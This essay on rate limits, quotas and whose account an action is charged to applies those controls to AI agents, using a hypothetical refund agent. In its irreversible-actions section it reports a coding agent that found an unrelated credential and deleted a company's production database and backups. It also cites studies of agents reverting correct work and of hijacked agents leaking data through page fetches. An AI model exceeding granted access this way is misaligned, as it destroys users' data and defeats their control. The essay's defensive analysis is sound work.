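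Getting a limiter onto enough machines proved difficult. IT World Canada's *HP puts choke hold on virus throttling product* reports that HP at first held back its throttle because it required operating system changes that HP could not make to Windows. HP later sold the throttle in a $149 add-on for its servers and offered it on some of its switches, according to CRN's *HP Software Strangles Worms*. Microsoft, which could change Windows, added a limiter in a 2004 update to Windows XP. Its guide to the update, *Part 2*, describes a limit on outgoing connections still awaiting an answer, with any excess held in a queue that empties at a fixed rate. Ordinary programs seldom have many unanswered connections, so most users would never have reached the limit.

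### Password guessing

Worms and floods are noticeable because they are fast, but password guessing doesn't have to be. This is especially true of credential stuffing, where an attacker takes usernames and passwords leaked from one site and tries them on another. Many people reuse passwords, so one attempt per account can be enough.

*Araña*, a study of login records from two universities, measured such attacks in 34 million logins over seven months. The researchers sorted the logins into 453,361 sets and discarded those that looked harmless, such as sets from addresses where most logins succeeded. They grouped the remaining 8,125 sets by similarity and inspected the groups by hand, which left 29 attack campaigns. Together, these campaigns used 2,424 addresses to make 363,051 login attempts against 163,924 accounts and broke into 1,157 of them.

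That comes to 2.2 attempts per account, no more than an honest user might make after mistyping a password. A limit of five attempts a minute on each account would therefore have stopped few of them. A limit on total logins would have done no better, because the attacks made up only about 1% of all logins. Each address made 150 attempts on average, so a limit per address looks more promising, at least against campaigns that sent their attempts in bursts.

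But an attacker can adapt to a per-address limit by slowing down. Suppose the universities had allowed each address only five attempts a day, which would be too few for a campus building where hundreds of people share one address. An attacker with 2,424 addresses could still have made 12,120 attempts a day and finished all 363,051 in 30 days. At the same success rate, the attacker would still have compromised 1,157 accounts.

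The study probably undercounted attacks. Its method looks for sets of logins that resemble one another and differ from normal use, so it would tend to miss the attackers who imitate normal users best. Rate limits are also least likely to catch those attackers.

### Crawlers

AI training crawlers can spread their requests even more thinly. In March 2025, Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, reported that crawlers were reaching it from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home internet connections, and that no address made more than one request in any period SourceHut measured. The crawlers also requested pages that take a lot of computing to produce, such as the full change history of a file, and DeVault reported dozens of short outages a week.

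A limit per address cannot be set below one request, so it has no effect on a crawler like this. If the crawler made two requests a day from each of 100,000 addresses, it would copy a million-page site in five days, and each address would look like a person who followed a link and read one more page. Commercial proxy services make this practical by renting out access to home connections, so the operator doesn't need a botnet or any extra computers.

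The spread also makes crawlers hard to tell from the floods described above. According to DataDome, a typical large scraping campaign uses a few hundred networks, far fewer than the 16,402 in the April flood, but to a small site either one looks like a sudden crowd of new visitors. The site can limit its total traffic to keep its servers running, but this turns away readers along with crawlers. Some sites have instead made each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it gets a page, so a crawler has to do extra computation for every new address it uses.

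### When a limit per source works

These cases suggest four conditions for a limit per source to work, and each has a counterpart in the retailer's refunds.

For a rate limit to work well, the attack has to run far above the normal rate. Nimda tried 120 new addresses a second on machines that normally contacted about one, so HP could easily set a limit between the two. The password guessers stayed too close to the normal rate for that. If a refund agent normally issues five refunds an hour, a hijacked one that pays out as fast as it can would stand out as Nimda did. If the attacker takes one improper refund an hour, the agent's rate looks normal, and the limit only keeps the loss from growing faster.

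Rate limits also work only when harm grows with volume. A site can answer the first 10,000 requests of a flood without trouble, and a worm that reaches fewer machines infects fewer. Limiting the number of refunds of at most $50 likewise limits the total loss. But one correct password opens an account, and one email can give away the retailer's whole customer list, so even a limit of one such action a day may be too high.

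A limit per source works only if attackers can't easily multiply their sources. The attackers behind Rapid Reset had 20,000 machines, few enough for a limit on each machine to matter, but the April flood came from 1.2 million addresses, too many for such a limit to work. The retailer meets this condition for its own agents, because it issues their identities, but not for outsiders with fraudulent customer accounts.

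Finally, all the traffic has to pass a point where someone enforces the limit. Throttles on half the machines barely slowed Nimda in HP's test, whereas a limit on the backbone covers every machine whose traffic crosses it. For refunds, the natural point is the payment service, since every refund goes through it. But if the agent can also give money away through a different system, such as by issuing gift cards or store credit, an attacker who reaches the refund limit can switch to that.

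## What happened when trading orders, papers and grant applications were capped

A single page request or connection attempt rarely does any harm, but a stock order commits money, and a paper or grant application takes up a moderator's or reviewer's time. Caps on these actions are therefore a closer guide to capping refunds than caps on requests or connections are. Stock markets have the longest experience, because trading software has long placed orders without a person approving each one. Research archives, funders and booksellers tightened their quotas more recently, when AI made it quick to produce papers, applications and books.

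### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a software error at the US stockbroker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the loss to a counter that no longer worked. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

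Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped once the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, where Power Peg started trading with no working count to stop it.

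The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. The average loss per trade (h in the bound N × h) was modest, at about $115, which is little more than two of the retailer's $50 refunds. But nothing limited the number of trades (N).

Knight had limits, but none of them could stop these orders. One kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Another set a maximum of $2 million for the account where the unwanted positions built up, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of stocks it had not meant to sell. At a steady pace, the combined positions would have grown by $2.5 million a second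 and passed the account's maximum within the first second. If the limit had been connected, and the loss had been the same share of the position (about 7%), the error would have cost around $140,000.

Knight relied on its staff to notice and intervene. Its systems had emailed them 97 error messages before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool, but it lagged in heavy trading and did not display the limits. Knight had no procedure for shutting the router down, so technicians tried to repair it while it traded. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. From then on, a separate limit on each server would have allowed up to eight times as much trading, while a single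 limit on the whole firm would have allowed no more than before.

An ordinary rate limit would have reduced the loss, but perhaps not by enough. The router normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, so Knight would have had to set the limit high. Power Peg's original counter was a better control because it compared the trades with what the customer had ordered. The SEC likewise faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The retailer could similarly cap the total refunds on a purchase at what the customer paid. That would stop an agent from refunding the same purchase repeatedly, at any speed.

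### Controls on trading software

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, and it had applied in full since November 2011. The rule treats brokers as gatekeepers, even when a customer directs its own trading under the broker's identification. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
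- erroneous orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, either one at a time or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker sets the limits, and its chief executive certifies each year that the controls comply with the rule. Under a similar rule, the retailer would have one quota for each customer and another covering all 200 agents.

Knight had gone through this process and still had no working cap. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error that nobody noticed. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but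 did not check whether others could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle charges over the August 2012 error, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It is harder to know how many errors the rule has prevented, because orders that brokers block seldom become public.

The EU's rules are more specific about what to count. RTS 6, a technical standard that took effect in 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order. They must also limit how many messages they send to an exchange, counting changes and cancellations as well as new orders. A trader therefore can't get around the limit by cancelling orders, as the Rapid Reset attackers did with web requests.

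RTS 6 also requires an execution throttle, which counts how many times a trading strategy has run and disables the system after a set number until a designated member of staff turns it back on. It is in effect a token bucket that only a person can refill. A throttle of 1,000 trades on Power Peg would have tripped in under a second, after an average loss of about $115,000.

If the refund agent's bucket of 20 never refilled, the agent could lose at most $1,000 however long a fault went unnoticed, compared with $85,000 in a week at the earlier refill rate. But an agent issuing five legitimate refunds an hour would stop every four hours and wait for someone to restart it. That person would also have to check what the agent had been doing, because restarting it out of habit would have the same effect as a slow refill.

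In 2025, India's securities regulator introduced a framework for individual investors who run their own trading programs through a broker. An investor has to register a program only if it exceeds a threshold, which the exchanges initially set at ten orders a second. The investor registers it with the exchange through the broker, which has already verified the investor's identity. Ten orders a second still allows 27,000 orders in 45 minutes, so the threshold does little to limit losses. It mainly gives exchanges a record of the faster programs and who runs them.

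### Quotas on what people submit

Writing a paper used to take long enough to limit how many one person could submit. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) gives this change as a reason for the new quota at arXiv, the largest server for preprints, papers that researchers share before journals review them. Moderators once had to restrain only the few people who submitted far more than anyone could normally write. With AI tools, it is no longer clear what a normal rate is, and arXiv calls its quota a stopgap while it works that out.

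The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and Amazon, through its self-publishing service Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), have set quotas for similar reasons. The three differ in what they count and how strict they are:

| | arXiv, from October 2026 | NIH, from September 2025 | Amazon, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 2 papers a calendar month | 6 applications a year | 3 new books a day |
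| Counted against | the person who submits the paper | every principal investigator on the application | the publishing account |
| Who vouches for the identity | an established author, for newcomers | the investigator's institution | Amazon |
| Above the limit | the submitter waits for the next month | NIH does not accept the application | Amazon notifies the user, who can request an exception |
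| Most in a year | 24 | 6 | 1,095 |

### arXiv

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Volunteers moderate the submissions. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors for taking up too much of the volunteers' time with low-quality papers. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv already limited some authors' submissions, but had left this to individual moderators.

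arXiv's quota covers all subjects together and includes rejected papers, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon. Counting rejections makes sense because a moderator, unlike a software limiter, has to do work to turn a paper down.

Because arXiv's limit applies per calendar month, a researcher could submit two papers on October 31 and two more on November 1. But since 2024, arXiv has also allowed each person only three active submissions at a time, so the fourth paper would have to wait if the other three were still active.

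Total submissions to arXiv still rose after the new quota. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. October has one more day but the same number of weekdays, so the daily rate rose between 1% and 4%, depending on how much people submit at weekends.

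The total could rise like this even if the quota worked, because the quota limits each submitter and not the total. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people submitted five papers each in September. The quota would have cut their 2,500 papers to 1,000 in October, but the total would still have reached 42,152 if everyone else's submissions had grown by 9%, from 37,863 to 41,152. That could happen if more people started submitting, or if people who used to submit one paper a month began to submit two. Judging the quota by the total would require an estimate of how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions had grown by an average of almost 3% a month over the previous two years, so a rise was likely anyway.

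The quota may also have moved some papers from one submitter to another. It doesn't count papers that a co-author submits, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would take turns submitting. If five researchers write all their papers together and one of them submitted ten in September, they could still submit ten in October by submitting two each. The October total doesn't show how common this was.

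The records of individual submitters would be more informative. If the quota works as intended, the heaviest submitters should appear as authors on fewer papers. If they appear on as many as before, with the papers submitted through co-authors' accounts, they are getting around the quota. The time moderators spend on each group of authors would matter even more, because arXiv introduced the quota to share that time fairly, not to shrink the archive.

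arXiv could close the gap by counting each paper against all its authors, but that would create a different problem. A professor who worked with ten students on one paper each would use up the quota after two papers, and eight students would have to wait although each had written only one. Counting only the submitter avoids punishing them, at the cost of letting groups take turns.

Inventing new submitters to get around arXiv's quota is harder. Since January 2026, newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. In May, arXiv also announced one-year bans for researchers who submit low-quality AI-generated papers, which gives people a reason not to lend out their names. But an established research group already has plenty of legitimate submitters, so it does not need to invent any.

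Avasthi (2026) objects to the quota even if it works. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi argues that arXiv is limiting the science that enters the record to what volunteers have time to check. The objection is strongest for researchers who do good work quickly, because the quota treats their third paper of the month the same as a spammer's. But moderators' time is scarce, and without a quota the heaviest submitters take more of it from everyone else. A group can still publish more than two papers a month if its members take turns submitting, and this gap makes the rule less harmful to honest, productive teams.

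### Grant applications

NIH set its quota after finding evidence that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications each, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). Relatively few applications came from investigators who averaged more than six a year. The quota would turn away at least 34 applications from anyone who submitted more than 40.

Unlike arXiv, NIH counts each application against the quota of everyone who leads it. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that the limit of six applications a year covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, whether a person is the only principal investigator or one of several. Training grants and conference grants are exempt. Five investigators who jointly lead every application can submit only six a year between them, but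 they can submit 30 if they take turns as sole leader. However, the sole leader is responsible for the project if NIH funds it, so lending one's name to a grant application is a bigger commitment than submitting a colleague's paper.

NIH counts each application towards the year in which its advisory council is due to consider it, not the year in which the investigator submits it. Applications due from late September 2025 onwards counted towards 2026. An investigator could therefore submit six applications for the last council round of one year and six more for the first round of the next.

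Universities do some of the checking. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators there to certify that an application contains their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop it. The university can easily tell who is applying, but it has a much harder time telling how much of the text came from a model, which nobody needs to know to enforce the quota.

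There is little evidence yet of what the quota has changed. The total number of applications would be a poor measure here too, because so few investigators submitted more than six before the quota that even perfect enforcement would barely reduce the total.

### Self-published books

Amazon's quota is much looser. Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles* reports that Amazon lowered its limit to three new titles a day to "help protect against abuse", although Amazon had not seen a spike in new books and expected the change to affect very few publishers. Amazon said the earlier limit was higher but would not disclose it, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*.

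At first, Amazon did not publish the new number either. It told ALLi, an association of self-published authors, that this was deliberate and would let it respond as the situation developed. Keeping a limit secret also makes it slightly harder for someone to stay just below it, but news outlets reported the number within days, and Amazon confirmed it to the Authors Guild, which represents writers. Anyone uploading books by program could also have found the limit by continuing until Amazon refused one.

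Nothing in Amazon's statements indicates that its quota of three books a day reduced the number of AI-generated books, and a limit that high could hardly do so except among the most prolific publishers. The quota puts almost no burden on honest users, because hardly any human author writes that quickly, and the few it does affect can ask for an exception. But a single account can still publish more than a thousand books a year, and someone with ten accounts could publish more than ten thousand.

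## Choosing which actions to count and how much each costs

arXiv counts papers and Amazon counts books, and one paper takes a moderator roughly as much time as another. An agent's actions vary far more. One tool call may look up a parcel, and the next may delete every order the retailer has ever taken. If a limiter counts each as one action, an agent that can make 1,000 lookups an hour can also make 1,000 deletions.

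### Why requests are a poor measure

A single request to an agent can trigger almost any number of actions. If a manager types "refund everyone whose parcel was late", the agent may issue 300 refunds, but a limiter between the manager and the agent counts one request.

Placing the limiter after the agent, so that it counts tool calls, solves this problem, but one call can also have many effects. For example, a database command can delete one row or a whole table, and the command that deletes the whole table is shorter because it omits the condition that selects the row.

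Some services estimate the size of a request before they carry it out. The code-hosting company GitHub lets programs ask for nested data in a single query, and its *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* gives the example of a query that lists 100 repositories, 50 issues in each and 60 labels on each issue. Fetching the same data piece by piece would take 5,101 requests. GitHub divides that number by 100 and counts the query as 51 points. A user with the standard 5,000 points an hour can run it 98 times, instead of 5,000 times if each query counted as one point.

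### What each unit catches

| Unit | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Loops and endless retries | One request that leads to many actions |
| Model tokens | Runaway computing costs | Short commands with large effects |
| Tool calls | The same action repeated many times | Batch calls and large amounts |
| Money | Total payments, however the agent splits them | Harm without a price, such as leaked data |
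| Records changed | Bulk edits and deletions | One small but important change, such as a new administrator |
| New recipients or targets | Spam, and data sent to strangers | Repeated harm to the same target |

Model tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and are unrelated to the tokens in a bucket. HP's virus throttle used the last unit.

Requests and model tokens are the easiest to count, because counting them does not require knowing what the agent is doing. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), added limits of this kind to its gateway for agents in August 2026. AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists requests, model tokens and open connections as the units, and each tracks a different way of running up costs. According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a retry loop shows up in the request count, heavy reasoning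 in the token count, and a long research session as a connection that stays open with little traffic.

These units measure an agent's consumption, not the harm it does, and the time periods are too short to limit most consequential actions. AWS's request limits apply per second or per minute, and even one refund a minute, at up to $50 each, adds up to 1,440 refunds and as much as $72,000 a day.

Counting money, records or recipients measures harm more directly than counting calls, but the limiter has to read these quantities from the contents of each call. That is simple for a refund tool that takes the amount as an input. It is much harder for a tool that controls a web browser, where clicking "next page" and clicking "confirm purchase" are the same call with different coordinates.

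Google's *Resolve errors* describes a daily sending limit for each Gmail user, in addition to the limits on requests. The sending limit covers every program the user sends mail from, so an agent cannot get a second allowance by switching programs. But refusals can start several minutes after the user exceeds the limit, and a hijacked agent could send a lot of mail in that time.

### Weights and separate buckets

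A designer can count some actions more heavily than others, or give each class of action its own limit. GitHub does both. Most requests that read data use 1 point and most that create, change or delete it use 5. Each address in GitHub's main programming interface has a limit of 900 points a minute, which allows 900 such reads or 180 such changes. Separately, GitHub generally lets a user create at most 80 pieces of content a minute and 500 an hour, including posts made through the website. At 80 a minute, a spammer would reach the hourly limit in just over six minutes.

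GitHub's stated aims are to prevent abuse and keep the service available, and its weights poorly reflect how harmful an action is. Deleting something and adding a comment both use 5 points, apart from some exceptions whose point values GitHub doesn't disclose.

To see what weights would have to do to limit harm, suppose that an action of type i costs cᵢ tokens and does at most hᵢ of harm. An attacker who controls the agent will spend every token on the type that does the most harm per token. Over a time T, then,

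total harm ≤ (b + rT) × the largest hᵢ/cᵢ.

A quota limits total harm most tightly when each action uses quota in proportion to the harm it does, so that no type of action allows more harm per unit of quota than another. GitHub counts a change as five times a read, which would be proportional only if a change did five times as much harm.

Even well-chosen weights run into trouble when an agent does a lot of harmless work and a little that is risky. Suppose a refund agent normally needs 1,000 lookups and 5 refunds an hour, a lookup costs 1 token and a refund costs w. Leaving bursts aside, the shared bucket has to refill at 1,000 + 5w tokens an hour. A hijacked agent can spend all of them on refunds, which gives it

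(1,000 + 5w)/w = 5 + 1,000/w refunds an hour.

With GitHub's weight of 5, that is 205 refunds, or up to $10,250. To limit the agent to 10 refunds, the retailer would need to set w to 200. Each refund would then use as many tokens as 200 lookups, and an agent that issued 10 refunds in an hour could not look up any orders.

Separate buckets for lookups and refunds avoid this. The retailer allows 1,000 lookups and 10 refunds an hour, and using up one limit doesn't reduce the other. But an attacker can use up both, so the worst case is everything the two buckets allow combined. Weights still make sense within a bucket, for actions that do the same kind of harm in different amounts. A $50 refund should use five times as much of the quota as a $10 one, and an email to ten people should use ten times as much as an email to one.

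### How often agents act irreversibly

A separate bucket for irreversible actions is practical only if agents rarely need it. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic's February 2026 study estimated, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would use it about eight times a day.

The 0.8% figure has two further weaknesses. Anthropic could only judge each call on its own, so it could not detect a series of calls that each looked harmless but together did irreversible damage. It also sampled calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times is far more likely to appear in the sample than an agent that makes one payment. The share of agents that do something irreversible could therefore be well above 0.8%.

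The share of tools that can do something irreversible is larger than the share of calls that do. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes by how far someone could undo their effects. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for connecting agents to tools. About 62% only read data, and 21.5% are in the irreversible class. Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft labels with an AI's help and disagreed with 73, moving 67 of those tools to a less reversible class.

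Agents are also using more tools that change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates from download counts that such tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools do ordinary work such as editing files, so 65% is not the share of actions that are dangerous. The growth came largely from general-purpose tools that control a browser or computer, and calls to these tools are the hardest to classify.

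### When one action does all the harm

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and searched for a credential that would let it. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. One call took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it.

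PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit on destructive operations. A rate limit would not have saved the database, because even a limit of one deletion a year allows the first. In the bound N × h, N was already 1 and h was most of the company's data. A limit would only have stopped the agent from deleting a second database.

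The designer can sometimes lower h. If each deleted row uses one token, a strict bucket that holds 100 tokens never allows a command that deletes 101 rows. Many databases can report how many rows a command affects before the change becomes final, so the limiter can cancel it. But deleting a whole volume can't be done in smaller parts, and for such actions the designer has three alternatives to a positive rate.

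Requiring a person to approve each action before it happens works badly when people have to do it often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's contractor replaced one of each tester's requests with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

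People are more careful with bigger questions. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. This is a reason to ask only about irreversible actions. If an agent takes eight of those a day, its supervisor has time to read each request, but not if it asks about every file edit.

A system can also require an agent to justify an action before taking it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users wrongly accused them of mistakes, and the agents often responded by undoing correct work. A gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited evidence from its files or the user confirmed a second time. This reduced the overcorrection by about 72%.

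**Delaying an action** lets someone cancel it before it takes effect, as with a queue of refunds. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them through its website, but deletions by programs took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way on April 13, according to the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. In the PocketOS case, Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a delay would have reduced the disaster to a short outage. Railway later extended the 48 hours to deletions by programs. A two-day delay would be too long for most emails.

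Delaying an action is also safer than relying on undoing it. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, undoing an agent's edit by restoring the file's earlier version erased whatever other people had added since the edit.

**A rate of zero** means the agent cannot take the action at all. In AWS's gateway, a limit of zero blocks all matching requests, though it can take up to 30 seconds to apply. The ban has to cover every credential the agent can reach, not just the tools on its list. In the PocketOS case, nobody had given the agent a credential for deleting volumes, but it found one and called Railway directly.

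### Rules over sequences of actions

Some harmful actions look normal in isolation. A refund to a customer's card is routine, unless the agent has already refunded the same order. Along with its rate limits, AWS introduced temporal policies, which allow or refuse a call based on what the agent has done so far in the session. Customers write these policies in Dogwood, an open-source language released by AWS.

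AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) applies them to an imaginary agent that trades for a private bank's clients. Its rules include these:

- Trades in one session may not exceed $60,000 in total.
- Each trade over $25,000 needs an advisor's approval, and one approval covers one trade.
- The agent may trade only in a portfolio that belongs to the client it looked up.
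- After 15 minutes without contact from the advisor, the agent can no longer trade.

The $60,000 cap is a quota counted in dollars, but the other rules limit which actions are acceptable, which a token bucket cannot do. They keep a hijacked agent from using its quota on the worst actions. The retailer could require that each refund be for an order the agent has just looked up and go to the card that paid for it. An attacker with a quota of 20 refunds would then need 20 real orders from customers who were taking part in the fraud.

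Waghmare and Sufi tested one sequence rule on recordings of 2,158 agent runs. Once an agent had read data, the rule required approval for any action that could send data out. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Requiring approval before every write would have caught 18 of these actions, while the sequence rule would have caught all 29. It caught the other 11 only because it treated web page fetches as possible leaks. A fetch looks like a read, but the agent can put stolen data into the address it requests. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the sequence rule raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. The recordings came from a single, older model, and nobody reran the agents with the rule in force, so it is unclear how they would have responded to a refusal.

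Sequence rules are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 cap that requests three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives, whereas one that adds up requests blocks the third. But counting requests also uses up the allowance on failed attempts, so a limiter may need to return tokens when an action fails.

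AWS's example counts the wrong action. The code it published for the $60,000 cap adds up an amount from the agent's requests for market prices instead of its trades, so an agent could look up one price and then trade any number of times without changing the total.

The larger weakness is that the history covers only one session, and the program calling the gateway chooses the session's identifier, so it can reset every count and total by starting a new session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that such a limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". The rules also cannot use events from more than 24 hours ago. A retailer that wants a firm cap on refunds therefore needs a token bucket that persists across sessions.

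### The retailer's three tools

Each of the retailer's tools can do a different kind of harm, so each gets its own unit and bucket. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Action | Unit | Weight in tokens | Bucket for each agent | Most in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Customer records | 1 per record | Holds 200, gains 1,000 an hour | 1,200 records |
| Send emails | Recipients | 1 for the customer in the open case, 10 for anyone else | Holds 30, gains 60 an hour | 90 emails to such customers, or 9 to other people |
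| Issue refunds | Dollars | 1 per dollar | Holds 1,000, gains 500 an hour | $1,500 |

Reads need a limit even though they change nothing, because an attacker may want to copy the customer list. If each record uses one token, a search for 5,000 customers needs 5,000 tokens, and a strict limiter with a 200-token bucket always rejects it. The limiter needs the record count before the search runs. GitHub solves this by requiring callers to specify in every query how many items to return from each list, up to 100.

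The email weights make emails to strangers, the most likely recipients of stolen data, use more tokens. An agent could still leak 200 customer records by attaching them to one email, which would use only 10 tokens. The retailer could hold any email with an attachment to an outside address until someone approves it.

Because the refund bucket is measured in dollars, the retailer can count store credit and gift cards against it too. The retailer sets a rate limit of zero for deleting orders and exporting the customer list.

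### How a wrong unit shows in the logs

For every call, the retailer should log the number of tokens deducted and the call's effect in dollars, records and recipients. Dividing the effect by the tokens shows whether the unit is suitable. In the refund bucket above, the ratio is always one dollar per token. The clearest sign of a wrong unit is a large loss that uses few tokens. For example, if the bucket counted calls and the agent could refund many orders in one call, it might pay out $9,000 in a day using only 4 of its 20 tokens.

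The opposite pattern is many refusals of harmless actions. If lookups and refunds share a bucket, agents might run out of tokens in the weeks before Christmas because customers keep asking where their parcels are. The log will then list refused refunds on days when the agents had issued hardly any.

Changes over time can also show that a limit counts the wrong unit. An agent that keeps reaching a limit on calls may start to batch more records into each call, without any bad intent, because batching is a sensible way to finish the job. The number of calls then stays level while the number of records per call rises. If the limit is on the size of each action, the log would instead show many actions just below the threshold, like the orders AWS describes that each stay under the approval limit.

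A retailer that cannot decide which unit to use for its limit can test several at once before enforcing any. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode, in which the gateway records what a rule would have decided but does not act on it. After a few weeks, the retailer can check which limits would have stopped the improper refunds, and how many proper ones each would have refused.

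## Choosing whose quota an action is charged to

The retailer could count a refund against the quota of any of several identities, from the network address the call came from to the company as a whole. The choice determines k, the number of quotas, in the worst case of k × N × h. If the whole company shares one quota, k is 1. If each agent has its own, k is 200. If each chat session has its own, k has no upper limit, because anyone can open another chat.

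### Seven identities and four tests

An identity suits a quota if it has four properties. It is stable, so nobody can get a fresh quota by changing it. Getting additional identities takes money or effort, because a party with k identities gets k quotas. It can be traced to someone who can fix the fault or be held responsible for the damage. And when the quota runs out, the refusals affect only the party that used it up.

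| Identity | Stable? | Costly to multiply? | Leads to a responsible party? | Spares the innocent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Often changes | No, proxy services rent them out | Only to a network | No, many people can share one |
| Key | Until its holder replaces it | No, holders can usually create more | To the account behind it | Yes, unless several programs share it |
| Session | Rarely lasts a day | No | Only if someone logged in | Yes |
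| Agent | While it keeps its credential | Not for its operator | To its operator | Yes |
| User | For years | Depends on the sign-up checks | Yes, if the service verified the user | Yes |
| Role | For years | Yes, only an administrator can add one | To a group | No, one member can use up the quota |
| Organisation | For years | Yes, if it needs a contract or a payment history | Yes | No, one faulty program can stop the rest |

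Quotas that are harder to evade tend to be less fair. A quota on a key or session affects only the program that used it up, but anyone who wants a larger allowance can create more keys or sessions. A quota on an organisation is hard to evade this way, but one runaway program can use it up for everyone who works there. A quota on an IP address has both problems, because people can get more addresses and unrelated users can share one.

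Session quotas have the same weakness as AWS's temporal policies, because a new session resets the count. AWS's August 2026 guide, *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, advises against counting by any value that changes with every request or credential, because the gateway gives each new value its own full quota.

### Let's Encrypt and the price of a domain

Let's Encrypt issues the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. It charges nothing and asks for no contact details, so it has no payment card or verified customer to count requests against. Frank explains in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* that Let's Encrypt chose the registered domain, such as example.com, because domains are "a limited resource with real costs".

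Let's Encrypt's *Rate Limits* (2025) allows each registered domain 50 new certificates every seven days, whichever account requests them. A per-account limit would have worked poorly, because one IP address can open ten accounts in three hours and each account can place 300 orders in that time, for 3,000 in total. Under the domain limit, ten accounts requesting certificates for the same domain share its 50. An applicant who wanted 5,000 new certificates at once would need 100 domains, which would cost $1,000 at, say, $10 each.

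The quota also has to be charged at the right level of the domain name. The owner of example.com can create blog.example.com and any number of similar names for free, so Let's Encrypt counts them all against example.com. But counting every name that ends in co.uk together would put a large share of British companies on one quota. Let's Encrypt avoids this with the Public Suffix List, which contains the endings under which people register names.

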